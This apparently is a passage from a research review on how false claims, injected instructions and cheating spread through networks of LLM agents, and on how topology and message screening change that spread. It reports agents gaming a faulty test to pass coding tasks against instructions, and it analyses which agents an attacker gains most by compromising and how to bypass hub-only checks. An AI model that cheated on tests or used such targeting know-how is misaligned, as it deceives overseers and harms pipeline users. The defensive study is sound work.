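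Adding links increased the number of immediate adoptions only by exposing more agents, since the rate of adoption per exposure did not change. But the design fixed these numbers in advance. The model went with the higher displayed reliability in all 420 decisions, and answered that it was unsure when the scores were equal. Two of the six private scores, 0.74 and 0.78, are below 0.80, so with the starting agent rotated through all six positions, an average of one in three exposed neighbours had to adopt the claim. The averages in the table are therefore 2, 4 and 5 divided by 3.

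The last column levels off for the same reason. Only the two agents with weak private sources could be persuaded, and four links each were enough for the claim to reach them. The claim therefore could not spread in a growing chain, even though R was above 1 in the two denser networks. The test shows that grok-4.3 can follow an explicit comparison of scores and that the experiment delivered its messages as intended. It does not show how often an agent would believe a false claim that came without a score, or whether that chance would change with the number of neighbours.

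### Cheating among 256 agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a behaviour that spread without displayed scores. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass it. They were told not to write code aimed at the test, and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents running on gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code that failed the faulty test. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of ordinary agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later.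 Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

The planted agent can't have caused most of the cheating directly. Only six of the 191 ordinary agents in each network were its neighbours, so at most about 3 percent could see its code in the first round. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests that some of the other cheating came from agents seeing their teammates fail. In that experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. The 44 percent figure may also overstate the influence of neighbours, because cheating neighbours are most common where something else makes cheating likely. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

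Vaid's experiment gave every agent six neighbours and varied only how the links were arranged, so it doesn't test the effect of density. Half of the designs used clustered networks, in which an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other. In the other half, Vaid reshuffled the links. Cheating reached 34 percent of agents in the reshuffled networks and 26 percent in the clustered ones, a difference that the experiment had little power to detect. More spread in the reshuffled networks makes sense, because an agent that copies a neighbour's code there usually has five other neighbours who haven't seen that code. In a clustered network it has only three, because the other two are also neighbours of the agent it copied. The simple formula uses six contacts per agent for both kinds of network, so it doesn't account for this difference.

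There is better evidence on density in an experiment that varied how many accepted cheats an agent could see.

| Accepted cheats in view | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

In Vaid's tests, most of the increase in cheating came from the first cheat an agent saw. This is close to the rule under which any bad input corrupts an agent. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and never cheated, even with an accepted cheat in view. For the models that did copy, the main risk of an extra link is that it may expose an agent to its first cheat. If 11 percent of agents cheat and are scattered at random, an agent with three neighbours has a 30 percent chance of seeing at least one cheat. The chance is 50 percent with six neighbours and 75 percent with twelve. This calculation leaves out warnings, which can also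 reach an agent through its links. When honest agents in Vaid's tests posted warnings, cheating was at 12 percent after three rounds instead of 30.

Other evidence on density is mixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that planted ideas spread much less in coding teams where the first agent could message only one colleague, who could then message the rest, than in fully connected teams. But the researchers had selected ideas that spread successfully in fully connected teams, which exaggerates the difference. Jenkins, in *Critical Mass*, reports a sharp density threshold for collusion among simulated agents, similar to percolation. By contrast, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, found that for most models a committed minority could overturn an established convention more easily in a sparse network than in a fully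 connected one.

In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants that opened a corrupted file adopted its content in 69 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model, but only 18 to 55 percent of the files that uncorrupted assistants opened were corrupted. Exposure was therefore the main limit on the spread, which suggests that more contact would increase the spread. However, the share of assistants affected varied little between light workloads, in which each assistant received an average of 1.2 files from others, and heavy ones, in which each received 4.6. The heavier workloads also involved more people and lasted longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra contacts.

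## How much depends on which agent is compromised

A contagion model whose agents are all alike cannot show an attacker which agent to compromise first. Real pipelines have supervisors and workers, and Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how much the starting point matters. They put a false claim, an outdated notice about where some data was stored, into one agent's instructions and measured what share of the agents went on to use it. They ran the test in CrewAI and LangGraph, two software frameworks that can arrange agents as a star, in which a supervisor at the hub exchanges messages with workers that do not message each other.

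| Framework | Claim starts at the hub | Claim starts at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

An attacker who picked one of the four agents at random would corrupt about 37 percent of the agents in CrewAI and 32 percent in LangGraph. Choosing the hub instead raises those figures by 63 and 68 percentage points, respectively.

The figures for workers are surprisingly low. In a team of four, one worker using the claim would already make the figure 25 percent, even if no other agent adopted it. If the figures include the worker that received the claim, that worker must often have failed to use it, perhaps because the supervisor never gave it a relevant task. The ratios may therefore partly reflect how often a worker acts on a claim, as well as how far the claim then spreads.

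Xie and colleagues also tested AutoGen and CAMEL, in which all agents read one shared conversation. A claim given to the entry agent reached every agent there too. Replacing a star with a shared conversation would thus leave the worst case at 100 percent, but it would probably raise the damage from a random starting point to nearly the same level. Total damage from the best target cannot rise any further, and the attacker's advantage from choosing it almost disappears. (This compares different frameworks, and Xie and colleagues did not vary the starting agent in the shared conversations.)

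### Wiring does not explain the whole gap

Xie and colleagues model a team as a directed graph, in which a link from agent j to agent i means that j's output becomes part of i's input. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i uses the claim in round t. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_{j \to i}\big(1-\beta s_j(t)\big)\Big].$$

Here β is the probability that an agent adopts the claim through one link in one round, and δ is the probability that an agent drops it between rounds. The product is the probability that no upstream agent persuades agent i. One success is enough, so this is the rule under which any bad input corrupts an agent. While few agents use the claim, their number grows if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the matrix of links.

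In the model, the claim settles into a fixed pattern across the agents during early growth, given by the main eigenvector of the link matrix. The agent with the largest entry in that eigenvector is the most dangerous place to start. In a two-way star with three workers, the hub's entry is √3, or about 1.7, times a worker's. The measured ratios were higher, at 6 and 10.

A claim that starts at a worker should also spread. With the adoption probability that Xie and colleagues fitted for a star, 0.67, the hub would adopt a worker's claim within two rounds about nine times in ten, and would then pass it to everyone else. The supervisors must have been much less receptive to their workers than the workers were to them, unless the workers rarely repeated the claim. Both explanations are plausible. A supervisor's messages reach workers as instructions, while it can ignore the reports they send back.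 A model with a single adoption probability for every link omits this difference.

### More links, weaker links

To estimate β, Xie and colleagues tested four arrangements of five agents, running 20 trials of five rounds on each. They used a random codeword instead of a false claim, so the trials measured whether agents repeated text, not whether they believed a claim.

| Arrangement | One-way links | Fitted adoption probability | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
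|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 4 | 0.92 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 4 to 8 | 0.85 | 82% |
| Two-way star | 8 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Fully connected | 20 | 0.37 | 98% |

In the fully connected network, each agent writes to four others, while an agent in the chain writes to at most one. An agent with the codeword would get 4 × 0.37 = 1.48 others to adopt it in its first round, compared with 0.92 in the chain. Four times as many recipients would therefore produce only 1.6 times as many adoptions.

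The measured adoption probability of 0.37 falls between the predictions of the two exposure rules from the previous section. It would have stayed at 0.92 if each new link had added its full exposure and dropped to 0.23 if the links had divided a fixed total, so the result is closer to division. Dilution is a likely reason, since an agent that reads four messages may find the codeword in only one of them.

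These values are rough. The fitting procedure gives every agent the same starting probability instead of placing the codeword with one agent, so β also includes some of the effect of the wiring. Fits to records of actual attacks again gave higher values for the two chain frameworks (0.99 and 0.59) than for the two shared conversations (0.36 and 0.27). However, agents in a shared conversation write one at a time, while the model updates them all at once, and this mismatch by itself lowers the fitted value.

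The weaker links did not make the densely connected teams safer. In a further experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted one false claim as a message and checked whether the team's final product contained it. They ran each combination of framework, task type and wording 60 times. The table averages the results over the three task types and two kinds of persuasive wording.

| Framework | Arrangement | Runs in which the claim reached the final product |
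|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 96% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 94% |
| AutoGen | Shared conversation | 99% |
| CAMEL | Shared conversation | nearly 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | nearly 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 42% |

The chains and the shared conversations differ by a few points, while the two stars differ by more than 50. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap between the stars to how each framework coordinates its agents and routes their messages. The wording of the claims mattered even more. When stated plainly, the same claims reached the final product in about 1 percent of LangChain runs and 2 percent of AutoGen runs, although the figure for MetaGPT was 47 percent on one type of task.

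### Counting the agents downstream

The one-way chain shows that the early-growth condition can be badly wrong when a pipeline has no loops. The chain's spectral radius is zero, which puts βρ below even the fitted δ of 0.005. The condition therefore predicts that the codeword will fade, but the codeword reached 92 percent of the agents.

The condition describes long-run growth, but a pipeline that delivers its product after one pass stops before the long run. A chain of five agents has no long-run growth because the fifth power of its link matrix is zero. The claim still passes through every agent within five rounds, and the agents forget almost nothing in that time.

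Reachability, the number of agents that lie downstream of the starting point, is a better guide. If work passes along a chain of five once and each handover transmits the claim with probability β, a claim that starts at the first agent corrupts on average

$$1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \beta^3 + \beta^4$$

agents, including the first. With β = 0.92 this is 4.26 agents, or 85 percent. Allowing every agent a new attempt in each of the later rounds raises the figure to 94 percent, close to the 92 percent that Xie and colleagues observed. A claim that starts at the third agent corrupts 2.77 agents in a single pass, and one that starts at the last agent corrupts only that agent.

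In the billing pipeline, if work only moves forward, the planner has five agents downstream, each researcher has three, the coder two, the reviewer one and the publisher none. An attacker who ranked the agents by degree (number of links) would put the coder second, with four, and the researchers joint last, with two. Ranking by reachability (number of agents downstream) puts the researchers ahead of the coder. Neither measure captures the danger of a compromised publisher, which corrupts no other agent but decides what customers receive. If the harm lies in the released product, the number of checks between each agent and the release also matters.

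Density and reachability are only loosely related. Connecting every agent in a five-agent chain directly to all the later ones raises the number of links from four to ten, but gives no agent any new downstream agents. Adding a single link from the last agent back to the first, however, puts every agent downstream of every other. The average number of downstream agents doubles from two to four, but the first agent already had four, so compromising it no longer reaches more agents than compromising any other.

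The extra forward links give a claim more routes to the same agents. The table shows the average number of corrupted agents after a single pass, including the agent where the claim started.

| Five-agent pipeline | Adoption probability | Start at the first agent | Start at a random agent | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (4 links) | 0.92 | 4.26 | 2.70 | 1.56 |
| All forward links (10) | 0.92 | 4.91 | 2.93 | 1.98 |
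| All forward links (10) | 0.37 | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.08 |

If the links keep their full strength, density raises both the total damage and the attacker's advantage. If the adoption probability drops as far as it did in the fully connected network, both are lower than in the chain. The value 0.37 comes from a network with two-way links and repeated rounds, so the last row is only an illustration. For an attack on the first agent, the break-even point is an adoption probability of about 0.64.

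### The agents whose files everyone reads

When corruption travels through shared files, an agent's position depends on who reads what it writes. In the 30-agent groups of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a few assistants did most of the spreading. The top three directly corrupted 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run. In one run, a file written at step 5 corrupted 14 readers over the next 41 steps. Those readers and the assistants they went on to corrupt accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections.

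Widely read assistants were no easier to corrupt. Among assistants that had at least five turns, 93 percent of those with many readers ended up corrupted, as did 92 percent of those with few. An assistant's position mattered for what happened after it was corrupted, but less so for the most resistant model, GPT-5.6 Luna, where no assistant corrupted more than three others.

The researchers placed three corrupted files with randomly chosen assistants in each run, so the study does not show how much an attacker would gain by targeting the most widely read assistant. But in 10 of the 12 runs, one of the three files led to more than half of all infections, which suggests that some starting points spread infection more than others.

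The same study found no sign that density predicts spread. Across 36 smaller groups, the correlation between the share of corrupted assistants and each network measure, including density and mean degree, was between −0.05 and 0.07. The correlations for individual models differed in sign. But this was a weak test, because every group had about half of its possible links and none was built around a few pronounced hubs.

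### One attacker among six

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements of six GPT-4o-mini agents. One agent argued for wrong answers while the other five judged whether 153 statements were true. The agents first answered alone, then revised their answers over nine rounds of messages.

| Arrangement | Two-way links | Agents the attacker writes to | Accuracy at first | Accuracy at the end |
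|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 | 93% | 84% |
| Tree | 5 | 2 | 94% | 75% |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 94% | 78% |
| Star | 10 | 5 | 95% | 67% |
| Fully connected | 15 | 5 | 94% | 80% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that more connected networks are more vulnerable, but the fully connected network, which has the most links, held up second best, ahead of the ring, the tree and the star. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of density from that of the attacker's position, because the reported network measures match a chain attacked at one end, a tree attacked at its root and a star attacked at its centre. The star's measures fit only if its five outer agents were joined in a ring, which implies that it was not a pure star.

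The attacker wrote to all five other agents in both the star and the fully connected network, so the two networks differed only in the links among the honest agents. Each honest agent received messages from two other honest agents in the star and from four in the fully connected network. Accuracy fell by 28 points in the star and by 14 in the fully connected network, so more links went with less damage when the attacker's reach was held constant.

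The result depends on the task and the number of attackers. The star was again the worst arrangement on common-sense questions, but on mathematics problems all five arrangements ended with accuracy between 83 and 86 percent, and the fully connected network was highest. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of attackers to five, the fully connected network's accuracy on mathematics dropped to 44 percent, compared with 89 percent with none.

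### Attacks that stop at the first agent

Some attacks never get past the agent they hit. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested two existing attacks, which succeeded in 37 to 77 percent of tests on single agents. Both attacks failed every time against three multi-agent systems using the same models. In the case Liang and colleagues examined closely, the browsing agent took in the harmful instruction, but it did not reach the agent that could delete files.

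The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single agents. An attack on a single agent counted as successful if the agent clicked on a malicious pop-up or gave a wrong answer, whereas an attack on a multi-agent system had to cause a harmful action such as deleting a file. The protection also depended on the attacker ignoring the pipeline's structure. Attacks designed to pass through several agents succeeded in 40 to 78 percent of tests on the same three systems.

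Dividing up the work can remove a safeguard. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests from a malicious user, with no compromised agent. A single GPT-4o agent completed 10 percent of the harmful browser tasks, while a hub with four specialists completed 31 percent. Each specialist saw only a small step that looked harmless. A hub that worked with one executor and reviewed the result after every action completed 3 percent. Both hub teams were star-shaped networks, so the shape of the network does not explain the difference between them. No single design was always the safest across browser, desktop and coding tasks.

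### Screening messages, hubs first

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that leaves the links unchanged. Their software intercepts each message, splits it into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns messages that contradict it to the sender for correction, along with the evidence. Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it, and the software has three modes for these. The fastest mode labels them as unverified and lets them through. The hub-first mode checks those that come from agents that combine, summarise or decide, and the strict mode checks them all.

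The final product was free of the false claim in 89 percent of runs in the fastest mode, 93 percent in the hub-first mode and 94 percent in the strict mode. In a separate test without any defence, about 2 percent of runs were free of it. On average, checking the hubs first gains four of the five percentage points that strict checking adds over the fastest mode, for about a quarter of the extra tokens. The results for the three frameworks look quite different from this average.

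| Framework | Clean products: fastest | Hub-first | Strict | Tokens per usable clean product: fastest | Hub-first | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | 94% | 95% | 98% | 17,000 | 24,000 | 52,000 |
| AutoGen (shared conversation) | 98% | 97% | 100% | 31,000 | 31,000 | 80,000 |
| LangGraph (star) | 76% | 86% | 85% | 15,000 | 39,000 | 39,000 |

Nearly all of the benefit of hub-first checking comes from the star, where it adds as much overhead as checking everything, presumably because most of the uncertain claims pass through the supervisor. In the shared conversation, it barely changes protection or overhead. LangGraph also had the weakest protection against persuasive wording. In the fastest mode, only 58 percent of its products were clean with one kind of wording and 77 percent with the other.

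Defending hubs helped less in percolation models, because a hub shielded from direct attack still failed when its partner in the other network did. Screening a hub's outgoing messages works wherever the corruption began, since it can also catch a claim that the hub picked up from a worker. Catching the claim early helps. In another of Xie and colleagues' tests, a correction at step 2 came after an average of one round of corrupted output, compared with almost four for a correction at step 6.

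The defence also kept the teams working. In the hub-first mode, 91 percent of runs ended with a product that was both clean and usable. Two alternative defences kept the final product clean in 76 and 79 percent of runs, but it was both clean and usable in only 16 and 11 percent.

These results depend on a reliable source to check claims against. Xie and colleagues built their own knowledge base, but a company may have no equivalent for a claim about, say, a new exchange-rate service. Their attackers also did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew that only the hubs' claims were checked could start with a worker whose output goes straight into the final product.

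## When more links help agents reject a corrupted input

An agent with no trusted record to check a claim against can still compare what several other agents tell it. It needs links to those agents to do this, so denser coupling can protect a pipeline as well as expose it to corrupted inputs.

### How many links agreement needs

The strongest case for density comes from the theory of Byzantine faults, in which a faulty node may send anything to anyone. In the problem posed by Lamport and colleagues, a commander sends an order to a group of generals that includes up to f traitors. All loyal generals must follow the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal. This takes at least 3f + 1 generals. *The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) covers networks in which some nodes cannot message each other directly. These networks also need a connectivity of at least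 2f + 1, where connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits the network.

With one traitor (f = 1), three generals are too few. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports being told to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent two different orders. If the lieutenants always obeyed the commander, a treacherous commander could make one attack and the other retreat. With a fourth general, each lieutenant has three reports of the order and follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two reports are honest and form the majority. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants share the same three reports and so reach the same decision.

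The billing pipeline has six agents, two more than it needs to withstand one traitor, but its connectivity is only 2. Everything the researchers tell the reviewer passes through the planner or the coder. If the two versions differ, the reviewer cannot tell which of them altered the message. With a third separate route, the reviewer could accept the version that arrives by two of the three. Adding one link between the first researcher and the publisher, and another between the second researcher and the reviewer, would give every pair of agents at least three separate routes. Further links would not strengthen the guarantee, because withstanding two traitors takes seven agents.

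The arrangement of the links matters as well as their number. The original nine links would be enough if the designers split the agents into two groups of three and linked each agent to all three in the other group.

These counts assume two-way links. According to Tseng and Vaidya's *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012), networks with one-way links still need 3f + 1 nodes, but Dolev's connectivity condition is no longer necessary. Lamport and colleagues also assume that every message arrives unaltered and that the receiver knows who sent it and can detect a missing message. If generals can sign messages with signatures that traitors cannot forge, agreement is possible with any number of traitors. A designer can therefore replace some protective links with signatures.

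The assumption that honest nodes follow the protocol is harder to satisfy, because a language model may miscount the votes or ignore the procedure. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* partly allows for this by counting some honest agents as faulty. A more serious problem is that the theorem fixes the number of traitors, f, in advance. A persuasive message can turn its reader into another source of the false claim, so f can grow during the exchange.

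The guarantee also concerns agreement, not truth. If a compromised researcher sends everyone the same false recommendation, the honest agents can all agree on it without violating either condition.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language-model agents often exceeded the one-third limit on school mathematics problems, and kept their consensus with up to six malicious agents out of seven (85.7 percent). This is consistent with the theorem, which covers orders that a general cannot check, whereas an agent that can solve the problem itself can ignore its neighbours. In the six-out-of-seven case, consensus among honest agents is also trivial, because there is only one.

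### When one neighbour counts for little

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, described a simpler form of protection that requires no protocol. This is the threshold model mentioned earlier, in which a node changes state only when the changed share of its neighbours reaches a threshold φ. For a node with a threshold of 0.3:

| Neighbours | Share that one neighbour makes up | Neighbours needed to change the node |
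|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 33% | 1 |
| 4 | 25% | 2 |
| 10 | 10% | 3 |

A single corrupted node can start a cascade only through nodes that one neighbour can change. Watts calls these vulnerable, and they are the nodes with at most 1/φ neighbours. A large cascade needs the vulnerable nodes to form a giant component of their own. Let P(j) be the share of nodes with j neighbours and k the mean degree. The condition is then

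$$\sum_{j \le 1/\varphi} j(j-1)\,P(j) > k.$$

The earlier argument about onward links applies here, but only vulnerable nodes count. The condition fails if these nodes are too isolated or too few, so it holds only in the middle range of density described earlier.

In a random network with a threshold of 0.2, the condition holds for mean degrees between about 1.02 and 5.8. With a threshold of 0.25, it holds between 1.1 and 3.9. With a threshold of 0.3, it holds for no mean degree, because too many nodes have four or more neighbours. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, gives the rule of thumb that cascades occur at mean degrees between 1 and 1/φ, which is 3.3 for a threshold of 0.3. That would be right if every node had exactly three neighbours, since one corrupted node could then change all the rest.

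Density also affects how much an attacker gains by choosing the target. Watts found that in sparse networks, the best-connected nodes are far more likely than average nodes to trigger a large cascade. This advantage disappears near the upper limit of the density range in which large cascades can occur. Cascades there are rare, but the large ones reach almost the whole network, and Watts considered this instability harder to anticipate. Adding links could therefore make targeting well-connected nodes less effective, while making the rare large cascade spread further.

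The upper limit does not always hold. Simulations in *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) produced large cascades in finite networks at densities where the theory predicts none. If nodes have different thresholds, there may be no upper limit. As density rises, each node has more neighbours, but the chance that any one of them can change it falls. According to *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026), the outcome at high density depends on which of these changes is faster. For example, suppose that one agent in twenty believes any single message, however many neighbours it has. Once the mean degree exceeds 20, each of these gullible agents has on average more than one gullible neighbour, and a false claim can keep spreading through them.

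An attacker can also start by compromising more than one agent. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that with enough initial adopters, large cascades occur whatever the threshold.

### Share, number or authority?

Extra honest neighbours help an agent reject a false claim if it responds to the share of its neighbours who hold that claim, as in Watts's model, because they lower that share. If the agent responds to the number who hold the claim, as in the simple contagion formula, each extra neighbour is only another possible source of corruption.

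Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how one small open-weight model, mistral:7b, responds to support for a post among the accounts it follows. They told the model to act as a social media user who wants to maximise engagement, showed it a post, and said how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. They used four short political statements as posts, two on migration, one on defunding the police and one on gun rights. For each post, they tested 147 different numbers of followed accounts, with every possible number of supporters for each. They repeated each combination 200 times, for a total of about two million queries per post.

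The model followed neither rule. An agent shared a post at most 1 percent of the time when two of its ten contacts had shared it, but between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. The table shows when sharing became more likely than not.

| Contacts | Share of contacts needed | Number of contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
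| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

An agent with 152 contacts would need 43 to 52 of them to share if only the proportion sharing mattered, or six or seven if only the number mattered. A single attacker therefore has less influence on an agent with many contacts, but this protection is much weaker than in Watts's model.

Baumann and Starnini then simulated populations of 1,000 such agents, querying the model separately for every decision. They ran 100 cascades from randomly chosen agents for each combination of network, post and initial proportion of sharers. When they raised the average number of contacts in a random network from 2 to 5, three of the four posts needed fewer initial sharers to reach half of the population. The gun-rights post needed more, about 6 percent of agents instead of 3. Agents with three contacts shared this post 82 percent of the time after one contact had shared it, compared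 with at most 23 percent for the other posts. Sparse networks therefore favoured the post that agents usually shared after only one contact had, as Watts's model predicts.

Density helped the other posts spread partly because agents decided again whenever another contact shared, and could never take a post back. An agent with a 5 percent chance of sharing at each of ten prompts will share 40 percent of the time. A pipeline agent that reads all its inputs and decides once would not accumulate risk this way.

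An agent's response depends on how many contacts it has, so a test with three contacts may not show how the agent will behave with thirty. Baumann and Starnini could predict cascades well from single-agent measurements, but only if they used the response for each agent's own number of contacts. The predictions failed when they gave every agent the response measured with 155 contacts. The predicted cascades took off from the smallest starting group in every network if that response was taken to depend on the share of contacts involved in the cascade, but hardly spread if it was taken to depend on the number involved. The evidence comes from one weak model and one prompt about sharing opinions, so the exact numbers will not apply to agents checking facts.

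Models differ widely in how much disagreement they withstand. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) reports tests of older models in which Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70 percent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini gave way to a dissenting minority. A designer could therefore rely on a few honest neighbours to contain an attacker when using Gemini 1.5 Flash, but even a clear honest majority might not be enough with GPT-4o-mini.

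It is also unclear how much one honest neighbour helps. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes two earlier studies with conflicting results. On visual tasks, models were less likely to conform when even a small fraction of their peers answered correctly, and an even split almost eliminated conformity. On multiple-choice questions, a single correct peer made most models more likely to conform to the wrong majority. Agents also adopt wrong answers more readily from peers that seem similar to them, so an attacker may benefit from imitating its target.

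Authority seems to have little effect on conformity. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested eight models with norms ranging from one that "a few people mentioned" to an executive order. Average conformity stayed between 80 and 88 percent and did not rise with authority. Hubs in star-shaped teams may therefore get their influence more from their position than from their rank, since every worker acts on what the hub sends.

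*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) varied agreement and authority together and counted harmful and beneficial changes of answer separately. Models moved from a right answer to a wrong one more easily than the reverse. So a link between an honest agent and a corrupted one is more likely to mislead the honest agent than to correct the corrupted one.

### Overturning a convention among 10,000 agents

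Passaro and colleagues tested density and the choice of targets together, on a far larger scale. Their agents play a naming game, in which two neighbours each say one of two words and score if the words match. Each agent chooses its word based on its memory of its last five encounters. Querying a language model at every encounter would take too long, so the simulations use tables of response probabilities that earlier work extracted from GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which are now old models.

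Populations ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 agents, and the attack tests used 10,000. In the attack tests, every ordinary agent starts with a memory full of agreement on one word, while a committed minority always says the other. The critical share is the smallest minority, as a share of the population, that overturns the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the median critical share over up to eleven word pairs, with the minority placed at random. The preferred word is the one that a fully connected population tends to settle on by itself.

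| Model | Preferred word, 4 links each | Preferred word, fully connected | Other word, 4 links each | Other word, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 16.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 43.5% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Fully connecting the agents made both conventions harder to overturn for GPT-4o and Phi-4. It also made QwQ-32B's less preferred word harder to overturn, but its preferred word showed no clear trend. Llama's preferred word was easier to overturn in the fully connected population, and a handful of agents could overturn its other word in either network.

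The extra links do not add exposure in this comparison, because agents meet one neighbour at a time. When all agents have equally many links, each has the same number of encounters whether it has four links or 9,999. Passaro and colleagues show mathematically that if neighbours changed before every encounter, the network with four links per agent would behave exactly like the fully connected one. The difference must therefore come from meeting the same few neighbours repeatedly. A committed agent in a sparse network probably converts its own neighbours first, which then reinforce each other's new habit.

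To measure the value of choosing targets, Passaro and colleagues placed the minority in networks with unequal degrees.

| Network | Best-connected agents | Random agents | Least connected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even, mean degree 4.8 | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Very uneven, mean degree 8.6 | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |

An attacker who takes the hubs of the uneven network needs a sixth as many agents as one who picks at random. This comparison uses medians over all models and words; the averages, 9, 21 and 37 percent, differ less. Link counts explain nearly all of the gap. The best-connected 2.6 percent of agents hold about 16 percent of all link ends, and so do the least connected 34.9 percent. Every link is equally likely to be used for the next encounter, so in each case the attacker must take part in about 16 percent of encounters, and taking hubs achieves this with the fewest agents.

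The denser, more uneven network is harder to overturn from random positions than the nearly even one, but easier from the hubs. The uneven wiring must cause the second effect, because a fully connected network, the densest possible, has no hubs to attack. Adding links evenly and adding them around a few central agents would therefore have opposite effects on the attacker's advantage.

However, the game has no right answer, so it measures how firmly agents hold on to a shared habit, not whether they can recognise a falsehood.

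### When links carry both errors and corrections

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles work together on multiple-choice questions that had right answers. The agents answered in order, each after reading the output of the earlier agents linked to it. Shen and colleagues began with every agent linked to all later ones, then removed links at random until only a chain was left.

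In one experiment, researchers made one agent give a wrong answer to 500 questions its team had answered correctly, then checked whether the team's answer became wrong. They also gave one agent the right answer to 500 questions the team had got wrong. Both errors and correct answers spread more in denser networks. The score for the spread of errors was up to 19 percent lower in the chain than in the fully linked network, and the score for the spread of correct answers was 10.5 percent higher in the fully linked network than in the chain. The team was most accurate at intermediate densities.

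The score understates the effect of density because it divides each agent's influence by the square root of its number of links. Removing this adjustment implies that a wrong agent changed the team's answer roughly twice as often or more in the fully linked network as in the chain. The benefit for ordinary accuracy was smaller. In separate tests with GPT-4o on six benchmarks, randomly linked teams averaged 85.3 percent accuracy, chains 84.5 and fully linked teams 82.2.

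Another of their tests appears to contradict the first. When Shen and colleagues planted a hostile instruction in one GPT-4o agent, the chain and the tree were among the designs that lost the most accuracy, up to 11.8 percent. A network that their software designed for each question lost 1.24 percent. The results probably differ because the first test averaged over manipulated agents in all positions, whereas the damage from attacking a single agent depends on its position. An attack on an early agent in a chain can corrupt the only version of the work that later agents see.

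Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones. This is sensible protection against accidental errors, but an attacker can use the same pattern to choose which agent to compromise. An agent that has many readers because it is reliable is a better target than one that other agents rarely read.

### Two opposite rankings of the same structures

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six existing systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with one faulty agent in each. Performance dropped by 5.5 percent in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in chains. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran more than 29,000 tests with lost, delayed or damaged messages and found a very different ranking. Flat teams completed 53.0 percent of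 tasks, while sequential and hierarchical teams completed 3.3 and 3.2 percent.

The labels for the systems in the earlier study leave out most of how they differed. The "flat" systems were a pair of agents that messaged each other and a single model playing two to five characters, so neither shows what happens when a designer adds links to a team. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' good results to a senior agent that saw several answers to the same task. In one of these systems, two debaters argued before a judge. Huang and colleagues compromised a debater but never the judge, so the study provides little evidence about attacks on a hub. In the chains, the faulty agent wrote the code, and the agents after it had no second version to compare it with.

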